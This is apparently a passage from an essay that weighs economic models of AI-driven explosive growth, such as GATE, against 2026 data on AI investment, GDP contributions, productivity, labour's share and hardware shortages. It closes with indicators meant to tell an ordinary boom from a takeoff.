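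Finally, GATE's planner knows how valuable automation will be and invests accordingly, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest roughly the right amount. The gap between $25 trillion and $0.38 trillion can therefore support opposite conclusions. If GATE is right, firms are investing far too little, and AI could raise growth far more than their spending implies. If firms are roughly right, GATE greatly overstates either what AI will be able to do or how quickly investment can produce it.

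### Do the models return their assumptions?

A common objection to such simulations is that their assumptions already contain their conclusions. Potlogea and Ho themselves attribute explosive growth in standard models to the economy's ability to add AI workers much faster than people. Anyone who accepts that AI will do all work, and that the economy can build more of it quickly, has accepted most of the conclusion. GATE adds more about the path to full automation, suggesting that growth could rise well before the last task is automated.

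Potlogea and Ho accept that no single model can include every bottleneck, but they argue that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable is choosing the result. This is why Epoch left its three additions out of the default version. They also note that critics fault GATE both for omitting slow adoption and the need for robots, which would reduce growth, and for omitting rapid software improvement and all technical progress outside AI, which would increase it. They conclude that people should not be highly confident either way. For example, they consider it overconfident to put the probability that growth will exceed 30% a year at some point this century below 1% or above 99%.

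Their warning about adding bottlenecks is fair, but a default version without slow adoption or robotics is no more neutral than one that includes them. GATE's omissions may not cancel out, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right. For example, software could improve very quickly while a shortage of capable robots still held back most physical work.

A better test is whether there is independent evidence for a bottleneck. Economists have estimated σ from data unrelated to AI forecasts, and engineers know how long it takes to build a chip plant or train a large model. Modellers can include such constraints without first checking how they affect growth. The models' early predictions can also be checked directly. If world economic growth isn't close to 23% in 2027, GATE's default settings will have failed their first clear test.

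## Observation so far: AI investment, output and expert forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.4% in 2027, about a seventh of the rate in GATE's default simulation. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's October forecast put growth at 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025. War in the Middle East had raised oil prices, and the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage. The IMF forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. Its economists assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, so their figures for 2027 are not evidence that it will.

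Total output therefore shows no takeoff. But a small sector can grow very fast for years before it affects the total, so any early evidence has to come from what companies are building and whether it has begun to replace labour.

### What companies are spending

Four US technology companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $140 billion for Meta. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis by a German stock-market site, compiled these figures from company reports. Adding Oracle brings the total to about $820 billion, roughly twice what the five companies spent in 2025.

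The $730 billion is a little over 2% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. It only approximates American AI investment, because some of the money goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI. Federal Reserve staff also point out that companies increasingly lease data centres, so part of the boom doesn't appear in their capital spending (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI investment could total $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.2% of GDP a year (reported in The Indian Express).

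IMF economists quoted in The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* found that investment in information technology, as a share of US output, was at its highest since 2001. The AI boom had therefore brought this share back towards its dotcom level, without clearly exceeding it, though spending has risen a great deal since they wrote. The consultancy PwC claims that spending on data centres "dwarfs" the railway and dotcom booms even after adjusting for inflation. This doesn't show that AI takes a larger share of output, because PwC used a projection of worldwide spending up to 2050, and today's economy is far larger than it was during the railway boom.

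Companies can no longer pay for all of this investment from their existing business. Amazon's investment over the past twelve months exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America thinks their investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Customers are also buying much more computing. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Amazon's grew by 39%. In the takeoff models, AI's own output pays for further investment. Borrowing and profits from older products now pay for much of it, so the boom could end if lenders or shareholders became unwilling to keep financing it.

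### Output this year and output later

Investment affects output in two ways. The first is immediate, because GDP includes the value of new equipment when firms buy it, whether or not the equipment ever proves useful:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, of which $80,000 pays for imported parts. Investment rises by $100,000 and imports by $80,000, so GDP rises by $20,000, the value that American firms added. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production counted in investment, and doesn't mean that the imported parts made the American economy smaller.

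This effect raises growth only while investment is rising. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth, although they would own more equipment by the end of the year.

The second effect comes from using the equipment. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value a year and its owners want a 10% return, every $100 of it has to produce about $35 in its first year. An investment of $730 billion would then have to produce about $255 billion, or 0.8% of US GDP. That would be a one-time increase in the level of output, and some of it would only replace what older equipment used to produce.

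*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the AI buildout as the kind of technical progress found in the vintage models, where only firms that keep buying new equipment benefit.

### The contribution to American growth

In the IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a yearly review of the American economy, staff attributed 0.5 percentage points of US growth in 2025 to all technology-related investment, which they called "far broader than" AI. The figure is widely repeated as the contribution of AI alone. Most of the increase in that investment seemed to be software investment returning to its usual trend after a weak 2024, and data centres and power facilities still looked fairly small relative to the whole economy. The review doesn't make clear whether the estimate allows for imports.

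The IMF's annual report later omitted the qualification and attributed the same 0.5 points to "technology investments related to AI". WAM's *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026) summarises the report, and Observer (2026) repeats that version. In January the IMF had put the contribution of technology spending at about 0.3 points for the first three quarters of 2025.

In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated a much larger share, about 39% of all growth in those three quarters. According to ColoradoBiz, Rubinton stands by the estimate but considers it probably the maximum, because it includes software, computers and research that may have nothing to do with AI.

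Soto and colleagues added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The table shows their results for two quarters in percentage points of annualised growth, as given in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
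| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The second net figure is nearly a third of that quarter's growth, which was 2.5% after revision, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). This net figure could still be somewhat too high, because computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, and the rest includes electrical and cooling equipment that may also be part of the investment total.

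Estimates that do not subtract imports are larger. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment equalled 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government later revised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, and the article concludes that AI is holding the economy back. But GDP also counts most of that equipment as investment, so the two entries largely cancel. Companies were also stocking up on solar materials before a tariff took effect in December.

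None of these figures shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Without the boom, some of the workers and money would have gone into other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since early 2025, and that spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. But AI has also raised share prices, which encourages wealthy households to spend more. The OECD (2026) found that US growth had averaged about 2% since the start of 2025, close to its estimate of what the economy could sustain, despite enormous AI investment. So far, the boom seems to have changed what the United States produces more than how fast its total output grows.

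Some of the missing output appears in the countries that make the hardware. South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times the IMF's forecast, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). Imports subtracted from American output count toward other countries' output, so they don't reduce the world total. Since the usual definitions of a takeoff refer to world output, the figures before subtracting imports are in some ways more relevant. But world growth slowed in 2026.

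### Productivity

Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics will probably raise these figures, because it published them before GDP was revised upward.

Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate a great deal, and the longer record is less striking. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised productivity growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed while AI investment surged. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947, according to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

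The IMF's annual report suggests that the faster growth of recent years may partly reflect AI. The IMF's review of the United States attributes the gains mainly to service industries, especially those that invest more in intellectual property and whose workers and firms move and change more readily. These industries also tend to use AI heavily, so a link between productivity and AI use could have other causes.

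Comparing industries over time is a better test of AI's effect on productivity. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the differences in growth between the groups had not changed much over time. If AI had begun to raise productivity substantially, those differences should have widened.

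Experiments find that AI helps people with individual tasks. The gains for a whole firm can be smaller, because faster coding doesn't shorten a project that is waiting for approval or testing. Many people also use AI only lightly. Official statistics may miss some gains because they often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in prices can look like a fall in output.

The IMF estimates that AI could add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Productivity growth has moved by more than a full point since 2024, so an effect of that size could easily go undetected even with perfect statistics.

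### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The drop qualifies the earlier finding that the share had hardly changed in the 2020s.

American hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0% over the year while productivity rose by 2.1%. If consumer prices and business prices rose equally, labour's share fell by about 1.1%, or 0.6 percentage points. That is proportionally faster than the fall in land's weight in industrialising Britain, which averaged about 0.6% a year. But land's weight kept falling for a century, and one year of data could easily be misleading.

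Labour's share of income was also falling long before ChatGPT, and capital's share had already risen noticeably by 2012. Market power, or a shortage that lets chip makers charge more, can raise profits at workers' expense without any automation.

Employment data give some evidence that AI is replacing people on a small scale. Stanford researchers found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed work was 19% lower than in work that AI can't easily do. Soto and colleagues think that firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff, and that the effects have not spread to the wider labour market. In September, layoffs across the economy were little changed at 1.6 million.

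### Labour in AI's supply chain

*Explosive growth from substitution* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI's price that pays for labour anywhere in its supply chain. If AI services needed hardly any labour, including the labour used to make chips and build power stations, their supply could grow without more workers. Total output could do the same only if AI also made up most of the economy.

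The national labour share can't show whether this is happening, because AI is still a small part of the economy. The input-output methods described earlier could:

total labour share = w(I − M − D)⁻¹

Here w is the wages each industry pays, M is its purchases of materials and D is its use of capital, all per dollar of sales. The calculation adds the AI company's wages to those of its suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

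For example, suppose an AI company spends $20 of every $100 in revenue on wages and $50 on computing. For every dollar of computing it sells, the data centre pays 5 cents in wages, wears out 50 cents' worth of equipment and buys 10 cents' worth of electricity. If wages throughout the supply chain account for 25% of the price of equipment and 15% of the price of electricity, the total is:

20 + 50 × (0.05 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.15) = $29.50

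These numbers are invented, but they show why the breakdown matters. About two-thirds of the labour is office work at the AI company, which AI might take over fairly soon. The other third is mostly in factories, construction and power supply, where machines would need to do physical work.

The essay's author knew of no serious attempt to make this estimate. Soto and colleagues' list of indicators, published in July 2026, doesn't include one. Researchers could do much of the work with existing data, and different people could study chip design, manufacturing, construction and electricity at the same time.

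The result could be misleading. If a shortage doubled the price of memory chips, labour's share of the supply chain would fall even if every factory employed as many people as before. A second measure, the hours of work needed for a given amount of computing, would avoid this problem.

### Signs of shortage

Prices suggest that the AI boom is already running into physical limits. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. Chips still deliver more computing per dollar with each generation, so prices probably rose because demand has grown faster than supply.

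The clearest example is the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which Soto and colleagues identify as an increasingly tight constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and dominate production of high-bandwidth memory. In the spring, a Samsung executive expected the shortage of AI memory to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Businesses in some parts of the United States have also struggled to find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them.

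Binder expected prices of physical goods to rise at the start of a changeover to an automated economy, so these shortages could mark the start of one, but they are equally consistent with an ordinary boom. A changeover should later look different from a boom, because machines that could build factories would let supply catch up without more workers. For now, data centres appear to be competing with other projects for the same builders and components.

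### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. In April the IMF projected that the US economy would grow 1.8% that year. Anthropic's economists modelled scenarios for 2030 in which growth would be 2% without AI, 2.4% if AI had a modest effect, 5.4% if the effect was substantial and 15.4% in an extreme case. Even 15.4% is only about half the rate that counts as explosive. The economists gave no probabilities, so the scenarios don't show which outcome they expect. Clancy and Besiroglu gave probabilities of explosive growth, but they assumed that AI could do most or all human work.

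JP Morgan calculated that US productivity would have to grow by 3 to 5% a year for ten years to justify the market value of the chip maker Nvidia, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects it to grow by 1.75% a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI companies would need about $3.55 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return on their investment. That is about a tenth of the average GDP his other figures imply. If all of it were additional output, it would add roughly 1.4 percentage points to annual growth over seven years. Some of the revenue would replace other spending, although falling AI prices could make the gain in real output larger. On these numbers, the companies could earn that return without producing anything close to a takeoff.

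New technologies also usually take about 10 to 50 years to show their full effect, according to Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge. Electricity's delay fell within that range. If AI followed the same pattern, weak productivity growth in 2026 would be a poor guide to growth in the 2040s, but investors would probably not wait that long for a return.

### Distinguishing a boom from a takeoff

Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a "buildout phase", in which firms install equipment before it has much effect on productivity or jobs. Both a takeoff and a boom that later fades would probably begin this way. The table lists the readings that would help distinguish them.

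| Reading | Late 2026 | Would suggest a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in AI-exposed industries | Higher growth than elsewhere, but the gap is stable | The gap keeps widening |
| Investment outside data centres | Buildings falling, other equipment nearly flat | Machine tools, robots, metals and power plants expand rapidly |
| Computer prices | Rising | Falling while production grows quickly |
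| Funding | Older businesses and growing debt | AI revenue pays for further expansion |
| Labour's share of income | Record low, after a long decline | Falls quickly where firms automate, while output accelerates |
| Labour needed for AI | No standard measure | Hours per unit of computing fall throughout the supply chain |

The second reading is the most relevant to capital accumulation. Data centres do not make more data centres, so an economy can build them very quickly without raising its self-reproduction rate. To raise that rate, it would need to use AI to expand the industries that make chips, buildings, machines and energy. Little current investment goes towards this, although firms could not invest in robots for this work on a large scale until capable ones existed.

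A crash in AI shares would not settle the question. Coyle points out that technology can keep its value when its investors lose their money, and trains kept running after the financial panic of 1873. But AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than railway track. If it lost a quarter of its value each year, then after a four-year pause in investment, today's equipment would be worth only about a third of what it is now. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but companies would have to replace most of the computing equipment.
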